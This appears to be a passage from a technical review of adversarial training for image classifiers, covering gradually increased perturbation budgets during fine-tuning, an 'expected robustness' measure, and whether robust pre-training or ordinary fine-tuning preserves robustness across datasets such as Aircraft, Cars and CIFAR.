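The abrupt switch at epoch 12 is the most informative failure. The model had learned to recognise cars by then, but its accuracy collapsed when the full attack began and did not recover in the remaining 38 epochs. A shortage of time can't fully explain this collapse, because training with a fixed budget from the start needed only about 25 epochs to begin learning on Cars. After a switch at epoch 25, the model had 0.8% accuracy with or without an attack, at both budgets, which is what a classifier would score if it gave every image the same label.

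Ngnawé and colleagues also tried drawing a new budget at random for each epoch, between zero and the target. With a target of 4/255, Swin-B reached only 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy on Aircraft, compared with 73.8% and 32.0% for the schedule. Random budgets average half the target, as does the standard schedule over its 50 epochs. The schedule's benefit must therefore come from using small budgets first rather than from a weaker average attack.

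An automatic version removes the need to choose hinges. It uses ordinary fine-tuning until validation accuracy levels off, then raises the budget steadily until the last epoch. In tests with Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B on three datasets, this prevented the collapses and kept clean accuracy within about a point of the standard schedule at 4/255. Robust accuracy was 2 to 7 points lower, probably because the model trained at the full budget only at the end.

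The loss curves for Swin-B on Cars suggest how the schedule works. With a fixed budget, the losses on clean and attacked images were almost equal for the first 20 epochs, and the latter hardly fell. With the schedule, the clean loss fell quickly at first while the loss on attacked images rose. As the budget grew, the loss on attacked images fell and the clean loss stayed low. By about epoch 37, the two methods had similar losses on attacked images, but the scheduled model had a much lower clean loss. Ngnawé and colleagues conclude that the schedule leads to a different local minimum, but they have no theory that predicts when this will happen.

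### Expected robustness

Ngnawé and colleagues also introduced a measure called expected robustness, which is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_{\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon$$

They estimate it by measuring accuracy at every whole colour level and joining the points with straight lines. For a target of 4/255, this means adding the three middle values and half of each end value, then dividing by four. The following figures are invented:

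| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 44% | 20% | 6% | 45.5% |
| B | 50% | 48% | 46% | 43% | 40% | 45.5% |

For model A, the calculation is (45 + 70 + 44 + 20 + 3) / 4 = 45.5. The two models have the same expected robustness, but an attacker with the full budget would defeat A on 94% of images and B on 60%.

Expected robustness is the average accuracy when attack strength is random and every strength is equally likely. But a deliberate attacker has no reason to use less than the full budget, since it also permits every smaller change. Ngnawé and colleagues note that users can replace the uniform average with one that fits the threats they expect. Expected robustness is most useful for showing how quickly accuracy falls between the two usual measurements, and it should accompany robust accuracy at the full budget.

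The schedule had the best expected robustness in all 30 combinations at both budgets, partly because its clean accuracy was higher. For ResNet-50 on Caltech at 4/255, expected robustness rose from 53.7% to 55.7% even though robust accuracy at the full budget fell from 40.0% to 34.7%.

### How much of the failure comes from the training recipe?

Other researchers have had more success with fixed budgets on some of the same datasets. Liu, Xu and colleagues (*TWINS*, 2023) adversarially fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255 and compared random starting weights with those from standard pre-training. The table compares their results with those of Ngnawé and colleagues for the same architecture and budget. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

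| Dataset | Random start, fixed budget (Liu, Xu and colleagues) | Standard start, fixed budget (Liu, Xu and colleagues) | Standard start, fixed budget (Ngnawé and colleagues) | Standard start, schedule (Ngnawé and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 49.0% / 31.8% | 64.7% / 39.9% | 53.6% / 26.8% | 67.6% / 23.0% |
| CUB | 12.4% / 3.7% | 53.3% / 19.7% | 30.9% / 8.3% | 59.5% / 8.7% |
| Dogs | 7.3% / 3.6% | 42.0% / 13.3% | 27.1% / 7.0% | 50.9% / 6.9% |

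Adversarial training reached higher clean and robust accuracy on all three datasets when it started from a standard pre-trained network than when it started from scratch. On CUB, clean accuracy was 41 points higher and robust accuracy was 16 points higher. Pre-training can therefore help a lot even when transfer is suboptimal, because "suboptimal" here means worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

The fixed-budget models of Liu, Xu and colleagues were also far more robust than the scheduled ones, though on CUB and Dogs they were six to nine points less accurate on clean images. The two groups used different pre-trained weights, optimisers and numbers of epochs. Liu, Xu and colleagues had almost twice as many training images for Caltech, but only about 11% more for CUB and Dogs. Their test attack, ordinary ten-step PGD, was probably somewhat weaker than Auto-PGD. Some of the failures in the later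 study may therefore come from its training recipe, particularly its learning-rate search, which took 30 minutes per configuration and selected for clean accuracy.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, by a team that overlaps with Ngnawé's, points to the same conclusion. It also used a fixed budget of 4/255 for 50 epochs, but with separate learning rates for the backbone and the new classification layer. The best model was a standard pre-trained ConvNeXt-B trained with TRADES. Its accuracy averaged about 66% over six small datasets, including Aircraft and Cars, and five test conditions (clean images, three kinds of attack and common corruptions). That average would be hard to reach if training had collapsed on Aircraft or Cars.

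Nobody has yet compared Epsilon-Scheduling with these better-tuned fixed-budget recipes using the same weights, so its advantage over the best fixed-budget training is still uncertain.

### Why did a fixed budget work on ImageNet?

Differences in data quantity, task similarity and budget probably explain much of the contrast with ImageNet. This is an inference from separate studies, since no experiment has varied the three factors independently.

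ImageNet has over a thousand training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000. In the splits that Ngnawé and colleagues used, Caltech has 57 per class and CUB about 27. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same standard models on CIFAR-10 and Caltech with a fixed budget of 8/255. Their ViT-B reached 87.9% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but 52.8% and 25.9% on Caltech. Swin-B showed a similar gap. Part of the gap reflects a harder task, since Caltech has 257 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten.

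An epoch also contains more images on a larger dataset. In the ten epochs before learning began on Caltech, the model processed about 146,000 images, which is about three epochs on CIFAR-10 and a ninth of an epoch on ImageNet. If a similar delay occurred on ImageNet, it would end early in the first epoch and take up little of the training.

However, a small dataset does not always cause trouble. Ngnawé and colleagues also tested Imagenette, which has roughly ten thousand training images. With a fixed budget of 4/255, Swin-B reached 97.2% clean and 85.1% robust accuracy, and the schedule added only 1.5 and 0.4 points respectively. Imagenette's classes are easy to tell apart, and the model had already learned them during pre-training. The starting model in the ImageNet ablation by Singh and colleagues also recognised all the classes already. By contrast, telling apart 100 aircraft variants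 depends on details that ordinary pre-training is less likely to capture, and a small attack may hide them.

The third factor is the perturbation budget. Singh and colleagues trained at 4/255, while some of the worst failures occurred at 8/255. If the budget is large enough, fine-tuning can fail even from a better starting point. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, full fine-tuning of a robust Swin-B on Caltech did not reach a good solution at 24/255 with either one-step or seven-step attacks.

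The Swin-B that switched abruptly to full-strength attacks at epoch 12 collapsed on Cars even though its clean loss was low. This does not fit well with Singh and colleagues' suggestion that a low loss on clean images gets a network through the early stages of adversarial training. The learning rate may explain the collapse. It was still above 80% of its peak at the switch, whereas Jeddi and colleagues, who successfully moved from ordinary training straight to attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, began the second stage with a low rate. Repeating the abrupt switch with a lower learning rate would test this.

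### Related evidence and other remedies

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) provides related evidence, though not a direct replication. It adds random perturbations to a network's weights during training so that the finished network tolerates errors in them. Gradients were smallest in the first epochs, and gradually increasing the perturbations improved accuracy on CIFAR-100, with larger gains for stronger perturbations. This resembles the pattern in adversarial fine-tuning, but the perturbations are random and affect the weights instead of the images.

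Gradually increasing the budget does not always help. *FrameShield* (2025), which trains models to detect unusual events in video, tried the approach of Shaeiri and colleagues and found no significant improvement over a fixed budget. Its models trained well at 0.5/255 but became unstable at 1/255 and 2/255.

Another possible remedy is to change fewer weights. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, run one epoch of adversarial training to find the 5% of weights with the largest gradients. They then fine-tune only those and leave the rest at their pre-trained values. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ViT-B fine-tuned this way was more robust to all four attacks they tried than one with all weights updated.

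But full adversarial fine-tuning already works on CIFAR-10, with 85.0% clean accuracy and 43.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD in their experiments. Their other datasets were CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 500 training images per class, so their method has not been tested on a task like Aircraft. It could have difficulty there because it selects the weights after a single epoch, and the models of Ngnawé and colleagues took more than 30 epochs to begin learning that task at a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255.

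## Does it help if the starting model is already robust?

A robust starting model usually leads to higher robust accuracy than a standard one, and often to higher clean accuracy too. The measured advantage depends on the baseline. Compared with training from scratch, it can exceed ten points of robust accuracy, but part of that gain may come from pre-training of any kind. Compared with starting from a standard model and fine-tuning it carefully, the advantage in clean accuracy can disappear, while much of the advantage in robust accuracy remains.

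### Adversarial pre-training

The idea goes back to *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019), which showed that networks trained from random weights don't catch up with pre-trained ones in robust accuracy. Other researchers had recently argued that pre-training only saves time, because a network that starts from random weights can match a pre-trained one in ordinary accuracy if it trains for long enough.

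They shrank the ImageNet photographs to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, and adversarially trained a wide residual network on the 1,000 classes. They then adversarially fine-tuned all its weights on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for only five epochs. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the test attack was 20-step PGD.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
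|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pre-training and fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

The method raised robust accuracy by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100 compared with adversarial training from scratch, while clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 points. Clean accuracy was still 8.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 21.8 points lower on CIFAR-100 than with ordinary training.

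Hendrycks and colleagues matched training from scratch by training only the last layer on attacked images and keeping all the other weights fixed. Robust accuracy was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, so the features learned from ImageNet evidently resisted attacks on images from different datasets. Overlap in subject matter explains little of this, because removing 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered the robust accuracy of a smaller network by about one point.

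The result also held under stronger attacks, though by a smaller margin. A PGD attack with 100 steps lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 57.4% to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, repeated the 100-step attack from 1,000 random starting points and measured 52.9% on 1,000 test images. That is 7.1 points above the baseline, which was tested only against the weaker attack.

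TRADES and the ten-epoch fine-tuning of Jeddi and colleagues both reached higher robust accuracy than the baseline on CIFAR-10 without extra images. Some of the 11.6-point gain may therefore come from short fine-tuning, which stops before robust accuracy on test images begins to decline.

### A case where a robust start made no difference

Hendrycks and colleagues reported that pre-training without attacks gave no substantial robustness. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, found otherwise when they compared standard and adversarial pre-training directly. They used three self-supervised tasks, in which the training signal comes from the images themselves instead of human labels:

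- In Selfie, the network chooses the patch that fits a gap in the image.
- In Rotation, it works out how far the image has turned, in steps of 90 degrees.
- In Jigsaw, it finds the order of shuffled pieces.

They pre-trained a network on each task with and without attacks, copied its first three blocks into a ResNet-50, and adversarially fine-tuned the whole network with perturbations of up to 8/255. Both stages used the CIFAR-10 training images, so pre-training added no new ones. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning, and robust accuracy is measured under 20-step PGD.

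| Pre-training task | Standard start, clean | Standard start, robust | Robust start, clean | Robust start, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie | 85.56% | 50.42% | 86.02% | 51.05% |
| Rotation | 86.66% | 50.95% | 85.66% | 50.40% |
| Jigsaw | 85.18% | 50.94% | 84.50% | 49.61% |

Adversarial training from scratch gave 84.72% clean accuracy and 47.22% robust accuracy. With the robust Selfie model as the starting point, clean accuracy was 1.3 points higher and robust accuracy was 3.8 points higher. With the robust Jigsaw model, robust accuracy also rose, but clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

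Starting from a standard model improved both measures on all three tasks, and worked better than starting from a robust one on Rotation and Jigsaw. Pre-training on images with random noise gave similar robust accuracy, between 50.2% and 51.3%. In these experiments, pre-training helped, but a robust starting model gave no added benefit.

The learning rate may explain the contrast with the earlier study. Chen and colleagues started fine-tuning at 0.1 and allowed up to 100 epochs, which could overwrite much of what the network had learned. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.001 for five epochs. Another possible explanation is that their adversarial pre-training gave the network more than a million new images, since research on unlabelled data suggests that robustness requires attacked images of this kind. No experiment has separated the two explanations.

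The gain of three or four points over training from scratch is also somewhat uncertain. The reported baseline was trained for 99 epochs, and the models with pre-training for 45 to 60. Robust accuracy tends to decline late in adversarial training, so stopping earlier may account for some of the gain.

### Extending robustness to larger attacks

Starting from a robust model can also help on the same dataset, when the engineer wants protection against larger perturbations. For example, Singh and colleagues trained their 4/255 ImageNet models for 25 more epochs at 8/255. The table compares the results with two sizes of the transformer XCiT that another group trained from scratch at 8/255, and with a ConvNeXt-B that was never trained at 8/255. All the ViT and ConvNeXt models have convolutional stems.

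| Network | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S | 8/255 | 63.5% | 25.0% |
| ViT-S | 4/255, then 8/255 | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| XCiT-L | 8/255 | 69.2% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 4/255, then 8/255 | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4/255 | 75.9% | 30.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4/255, then 8/255 | 71.7% | 33.2% |

The ConvNeXt-B trained only at 4/255 already beat XCiT-L on both measures. With the extra 25 epochs, its robust accuracy was 2.8 points higher and its clean accuracy 4.2 points lower, which is the usual trade-off. Its lead over XCiT-L therefore grew to 4.5 points in robust accuracy but shrank from 6.7 points to 2.5 in clean accuracy.

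Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned the extended ConvNeXt-B on smaller datasets at the same budget. It reached 93.55% clean and 58.17% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 74.83% and 34.24% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 8.6 points higher and its robust accuracy 5.1 points higher than those of a network trained from scratch with TRADES. Both measures rose, unlike in the 2019 experiment, but the network was also more modern and its pre-training used full-size images.

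### How robust features protect a linear layer

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple mathematical explanation for why training only the last layer works. It considers a classifier f(x) = W g(x), where the backbone g produces the features and each row of the matrix W holds the weights for one class.

Suppose the classifier picks class y. Its lead over another class j is the difference between their scores, (W_y − W_j) · g(x). An attack δ moves the features by g(x + δ) − g(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lead can shrink by at most the length of this movement times the length of W_y − W_j. The prediction therefore cannot change if every permitted attack satisfies

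$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \;<\; \min_{j\neq y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

For example, suppose the two highest scores are 5 and 2, W_y − W_j has length 1.5, and the other classes score far lower. The right-hand side is then (5 − 2) / 1.5 = 2. If no attack can move the features by more than 1.8, the prediction cannot change. If an attack can move them by 2.5, the prediction may change, but only if the features move towards the other class.

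A second theorem concerns the loss. With cross-entropy, the average increase under attack is at most

$$2\;\max_i\|W_i\|_2\;\times\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|g(x_k+\delta)-g(x_k)\|_2$$

The average on the right is the adversarial sensitivity score, which measures how far attacks can move the features. It requires no labels, so an engineer can estimate it before training anything for the new task. The formula also suggests keeping the last layer's weights small.

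Nern and colleagues tested the theory by training linear layers on top of a robust ImageNet model, which had a sensitivity score of 1.27 on ImageNet. The last column shows how many test images met the condition for a safe prediction.

| New task | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (photographs of scenery) | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
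| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

The same backbone was robust on one dataset and had no robustness on another, so robustness depends on the kind of image as well as the model. Nern and colleagues attribute the failures to the difference between ImageNet photographs and tiny pictures enlarged to the same size. A robust model pre-trained on CIFAR-100, whose images have the same format as those of CIFAR-10, had a score of only 0.98 on CIFAR-10. With its linear layer, it kept 42.2% robust accuracy there, though clean accuracy was only 70.9%. The matching image size may be one reason why pre-training on ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels worked so well for Hendrycks and colleagues.

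The theorems give conditions that are sufficient for robustness but not necessary. In the CIFAR-100 example, only 13.4% of images met the condition, although 42.2% were correctly classified under attack. The limit on the loss is also loose. For the ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, it allowed an increase of about 60, but the measured increase was 4.1. A high score therefore suggests that a classifier may be fragile but doesn't prove it.

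In practice, an attack algorithm also has to search for the largest movement of the features and may miss it, so a low measured score doesn't guarantee robustness. The first theorem covers only whether an attack can change a prediction, not whether the prediction is correct.

Most importantly, the theory does not cover full fine-tuning, which changes g itself. Nern and colleagues found that the score before full fine-tuning did not predict robustness afterwards. The theory therefore explains why a robust backbone helps when it stays fixed, but not whether adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network requires a robust starting model.

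### Is robust pre-training indispensable?

Liu, Xu and colleagues concluded in 2023 that robust pre-training is "indispensable to downstream robustness". Their ResNet-50 experiments at 8/255 included starts from random weights, a model with standard pre-training, and a model with adversarial pre-training at 4/255. The table gives robust accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Dataset | Standard start, clean | Standard start, robust | Robust start, clean | Robust start, robust |
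|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 64.7% | 39.9% | 75.9% | 48.4% |
| CUB | 53.3% | 19.7% | 65.7% | 26.6% |
| Dogs | 42.0% | 13.3% | 60.1% | 19.8% |

Starting from a robust model was clearly better than starting from a standard one, by 11 to 18 points of clean accuracy and 6 to 9 points of robust accuracy. But starting from a standard model was still far better than starting from random weights, so these results support calling robust pre-training valuable, but not "indispensable".

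A larger perturbation budget in pre-training helped too, though unevenly. When Liu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models on CIFAR-100, raising the pre-training budget from 1/255 to 8/255 increased clean accuracy from 65.5% to 69.9%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 24.8% to 27.7%, but dipped to 23.5% at 4/255.

Hua and colleagues also wrote of the "necessity" of a robust starting model, but their evidence is mainly about parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small share of the weights, or small added modules, and leaves the rest of the network fixed. Starting from standard models, none of these methods exceeded 20% robust accuracy on Caltech at 8/255, and linear probing stayed below 5% on both Caltech and CIFAR-10. This is understandable, because fine-tuning can do little about fragile features when most of the weights that produce them are fixed.

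Full fine-tuning worked best of the methods when the starting model was standard. From standard weights, a fully fine-tuned ViT-B averaged about 70% clean and 38% robust accuracy across CIFAR-10 and Caltech. Starting from robust weights again improved both, to about 80% and 44%.

All these experiments used a fixed perturbation budget, which often works poorly for standard models. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore questioned the claim in 2026, after their schedule, which increases the budget gradually, had made many failed runs succeed. They also applied both the fixed budget and the schedule to robust models. The table shows their results on Aircraft, the hardest dataset, at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under Auto-PGD.

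| Network | Standard start, fixed budget | Standard start, schedule | Robust start, fixed budget | Robust start, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 6.4% / 2.8% | 58.6% / 13.2% | 63.0% / 43.3% | 63.5% / 34.8% |
| Swin-B | 7.7% / 4.8% | 73.8% / 32.0% | 74.0% / 56.5% | 77.2% / 49.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 7.6% / 4.5% | 78.4% / 38.0% | 78.3% / 62.0% | 80.2% / 49.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 8.4% / 2.9% | 53.1% / 11.1% | 63.1% / 41.8% | 66.5% / 36.2% |

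With a fixed budget, models that started robust had 55 to 71 points more clean accuracy than models that started from standard training. The schedule removed nearly all of this gap for Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, and reduced it to four points for ViT-B and ten for ResNet-50. But the robust models trained with a fixed budget still had 24 to 31 points more robust accuracy than the standard models trained with the schedule. A robust start is therefore still much better for someone who expects full-strength attacks on a task like this one.

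The schedule helped less when the starting model was already robust. On Aircraft, it raised clean accuracy by 0.5 to 3.4 points but lowered robust accuracy by 5.6 to 12.3 points. A likely reason is that its first 12 epochs use unattacked images, which can reduce the model's initial robustness.

The choice between starting models is closer on easier tasks. On Caltech, the standard ConvNeXt-B with the schedule had higher clean accuracy (89.4% vs. 85.2%), but the robust ConvNeXt-B with a fixed budget had higher robust accuracy (67.1% vs. 61.5%).

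On Cars, one standard model, CLIP's ConvNeXt, beat its robust counterpart on both clean and robust accuracy. It reached 90.9% and 74.1% with the schedule, while the robust ConvNeXt-B reached 86.1% and 68.4% with a fixed budget. Hua and colleagues had found that CLIP could not replace robust pre-training, but they used a fixed budget. The CLIP model had also been trained on about two billion captioned images, many of which probably showed cars, while the robust model had been trained on about a million photographs. On Aircraft and Caltech, the robust ConvNeXt-B had higher robust accuracy than CLIP's ConvNeXt, by 11 and 14 points.

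This case disproves the claim that good robust accuracy always requires robust pre-training. The other results still support the view that, for a given architecture, starting from a robust model usually gives the most robust result. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the standard ConvNeXt-B was pre-trained on the larger ImageNet collection and the robust one was not. Extra data is unlikely to explain the result, since the other three pairs used matching datasets and their gaps in robust accuracy on Aircraft were at least as large as ConvNeXt-B's. Differences in the pre-training recipes could still matter.

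### Is a robust start worth its cost?

Robust pre-training takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense only if many tasks share the resulting model. One robust ResNet-50 in the comparison by Singh and colleagues was trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs with three-step attacks. That takes 400 passes per image, or roughly 500 million passes in total for about 1.28 million images.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset takes far less compute than pre-training a robust model. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned on about 5,400 CUB images for 50 epochs with seven-step attacks, which comes to around 2 million passes. Pre-training a robust model for this task alone would therefore take more than 200 times as much compute.

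An existing robust model can reduce the compute needed for each new task. Hendrycks and colleagues needed five epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, where training from scratch typically takes 100 or more. Some methods save less compute. The one Hua and colleagues proposed needs two rounds of adversarial fine-tuning, first for the last layer and then for the whole network. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* tested one-step attacks, which need less compute, in both rounds on Stanford Dogs. These attacks made no significant difference in the first round and slightly lowered robust accuracy in the second.

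Downloading a robust model removes the need to pre-train one. All four architectures in the Aircraft comparison have public robust versions, so starting from a robust model there takes no more computation than starting from a standard one. For the many models without a robust version, using a schedule takes less computation than robust pre-training. It also takes slightly less than a fixed budget, because the first quarter of training uses no attacks.

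## Does robustness survive ordinary fine-tuning?

Robustness partly survives ordinary fine-tuning if only the last layers change, but little remains at the usual perturbation budgets if every layer changes. An engineer who could inherit robustness from a public model could skip adversarial fine-tuning, which takes much more compute than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Retraining only the last layers

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, located the robustness inside a network by retraining it block by block. They took adversarially trained wide residual networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and divided each into 17 blocks. They gave the last block new random weights, trained it on clean images from the same dataset, and measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. They then repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three, and so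 on. Retraining only the final layers slightly raised robust accuracy, but it dropped suddenly when they retrained more blocks.

They then moved robust models to new tasks by linear probing, again on clean images:

| Source data | New task | Budget | Standard source, clean | Standard source, robust | Robust source, clean | Robust source, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.05% | 0.00% | 72.05% | 17.70% |
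| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.66% | 0.00% | 41.59% | 11.63% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.49% | 0.01% | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.84% | 0.05% | 68.88% | 15.21% |

Starting from a robust source model instead of a standard one raised robust accuracy by 12 to 23 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 11 points. The inherited robustness was only about 40% to 50% of that achieved by adversarial training from scratch on the new task. Part of the loss comes from unfamiliar classes. After its last layer was replaced, a robust model trained on half the CIFAR-100 classes had 25.16% robust accuracy on those classes but 15.86% on the other half.

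With very few CIFAR-100 images per class, linear probing, which trains only a new last layer, gave a robust ImageNet model higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning did. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave higher robust accuracy.

Keeping the last layer's weights small also helps, as Nern and colleagues' bound suggests. When they penalised large weights while moving a robust CIFAR-100 model to CIFAR-10, the increase in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves that, when each example is made from a few hidden factors, a last layer trained on clean data can inherit robustness from adversarial pre-training, whereas some networks that are optimal on clean data pass on no robustness.

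*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a new task from a few labelled examples in their input, without changing any weights. After adversarial pre-training, they approach the best possible robustness when given only clean labelled examples. Standard pre-training cannot achieve this even with unlimited tasks and examples. But adversarial pre-training can lower clean accuracy, however much data is available.

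### Keeping the features close to the robust source

Fixed features limit how well a network can adapt. Shafahi and colleagues therefore let all the weights change but penalised changes in the features. With g₀ for the backbone of the robust source and g for the backbone in training, their loss for one image is

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(h(g(x)),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\|g(x)-g_0(x)\|_2$$

This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. They trained only the classification layer for the first 10,000 updates and all the weights for the next 10,000. To save time, they computed g₀(x) once for each training image, so they could not use random augmentation. The table shows results for a robust CIFAR-100 model transferred to CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured at a perturbation size of 8/255.

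| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights change, λ = 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| All weights change, λ = 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| All weights change, λ = 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| All weights change, λ = 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Linear probing | 72.05% | 17.70% |

With λ close to zero, this is ordinary full fine-tuning, and robustness almost disappears. At λ = 0.005, clean accuracy was 7.3 points higher than with linear probing, and robust accuracy was almost unchanged. But adversarial training from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 87.25% clean accuracy and 45.84% robust accuracy, so distillation makes sense mainly when adversarial training would take too much compute or the new dataset is too small.

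The penalty applies only to clean images, which leaves a gap in the protection. By the triangle inequality, the distance an attack δ can move the new features satisfies

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\| \le \|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x+\delta)\| + \|g_0(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\| + \|g_0(x)-g(x)\|$$

The source network's robustness keeps ‖g₀(x+δ) − g₀(x)‖ small, and the penalty keeps ‖g₀(x) − g(x)‖ small. The loss does not limit the difference between the fine-tuned and source networks on attacked images, ‖g(x+δ) − g₀(x+δ)‖. This difference probably stays moderate because training starts from the source's weights and does not move far from them.

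Distillation can also slightly improve a robust model on its own dataset. Continuing to train the CIFAR-100 model on clean images with λ = 0.0001 raised clean accuracy from 59.87% to 61.38% and robust accuracy from 22.76% to 23.95%.

### Higher clean accuracy from robust models

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that robust ImageNet models often reach higher clean accuracy on new tasks than standard ones, although they are less accurate on ImageNet itself. They did not attack the fine-tuned models, so their results do not show whether those models are robust.

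They trained four residual networks of different sizes on ImageNet, both normally and adversarially, with up to nine ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. They then fine-tuned each on clean images from 12 datasets, by linear probing or updating all the weights. For each dataset they compared the best standard model with the best robust one, averaged over ten runs. The table shows clean accuracy on seven of the datasets.

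| New task | Linear probing, standard | Linear probing, robust | Full fine-tuning, standard | Full fine-tuning, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
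| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

With linear probing, the robust models did better on all 12 datasets, by an average of about five points. With full fine-tuning, their average gain was about 0.8 points. They did better by a statistically significant margin on eight datasets, and there was no significant difference on the other four.

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, reached a similar conclusion by fine-tuning 14,400 models on six datasets. Starting from a robust model helped most with few training images and after few epochs. It also helped more on house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters, the datasets least like ImageNet.

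### Why the pre-training budget matters

The best pre-training budget depends on the new task. Here is the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 after linear probing, from Salman and colleagues:

| New task | Standard source | ℓ2 budget 0.1 | ℓ2 budget 1 | ℓ2 budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 85.35% | 92.86% | 94.77% |
| Aircraft | 37.27% | 38.79% | 41.83% | 39.32% |
| Birdsnap (500 kinds of bird) | 48.35% | 49.19% | 45.38% | 37.10% |
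| Pets | 90.92% | 91.05% | 87.84% | 82.54% |

A change of length 3, spread evenly over a 224 × 224-pixel image, alters each colour value by about two levels, while a change of length 0.1 alters it by less than a tenth of a level. So on most tasks, the sources that transferred best were only slightly robust.

Salman and colleagues suggest that tasks with fine distinctions need smaller budgets. If two classes differ only in the value of a single pixel, and by less than the budget, adversarial training teaches the network to ignore changes of that size, so its features cannot separate the classes.

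To test this, they shrank the images in every dataset to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again, which removed fine detail. The best budgets then resembled those for CIFAR-10. On the original Pets images, a budget of 3 had lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by eight points, but on the blurred images it raised accuracy from 53.98% to 69.43%. Robust features therefore seem most useful when an image lacks the fine detail that standard features depend on.

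Relying less on texture and more on shape may also help robust models transfer. Utrera and colleagues found that a robust ResNet-50 was 20.1% accurate on ImageNet pictures with altered textures, compared with 11.4% for a standard one. But Salman and colleagues found that models trained to ignore texture transferred worse than robust ones, so ignoring texture cannot be the whole explanation. They leave the cause open.

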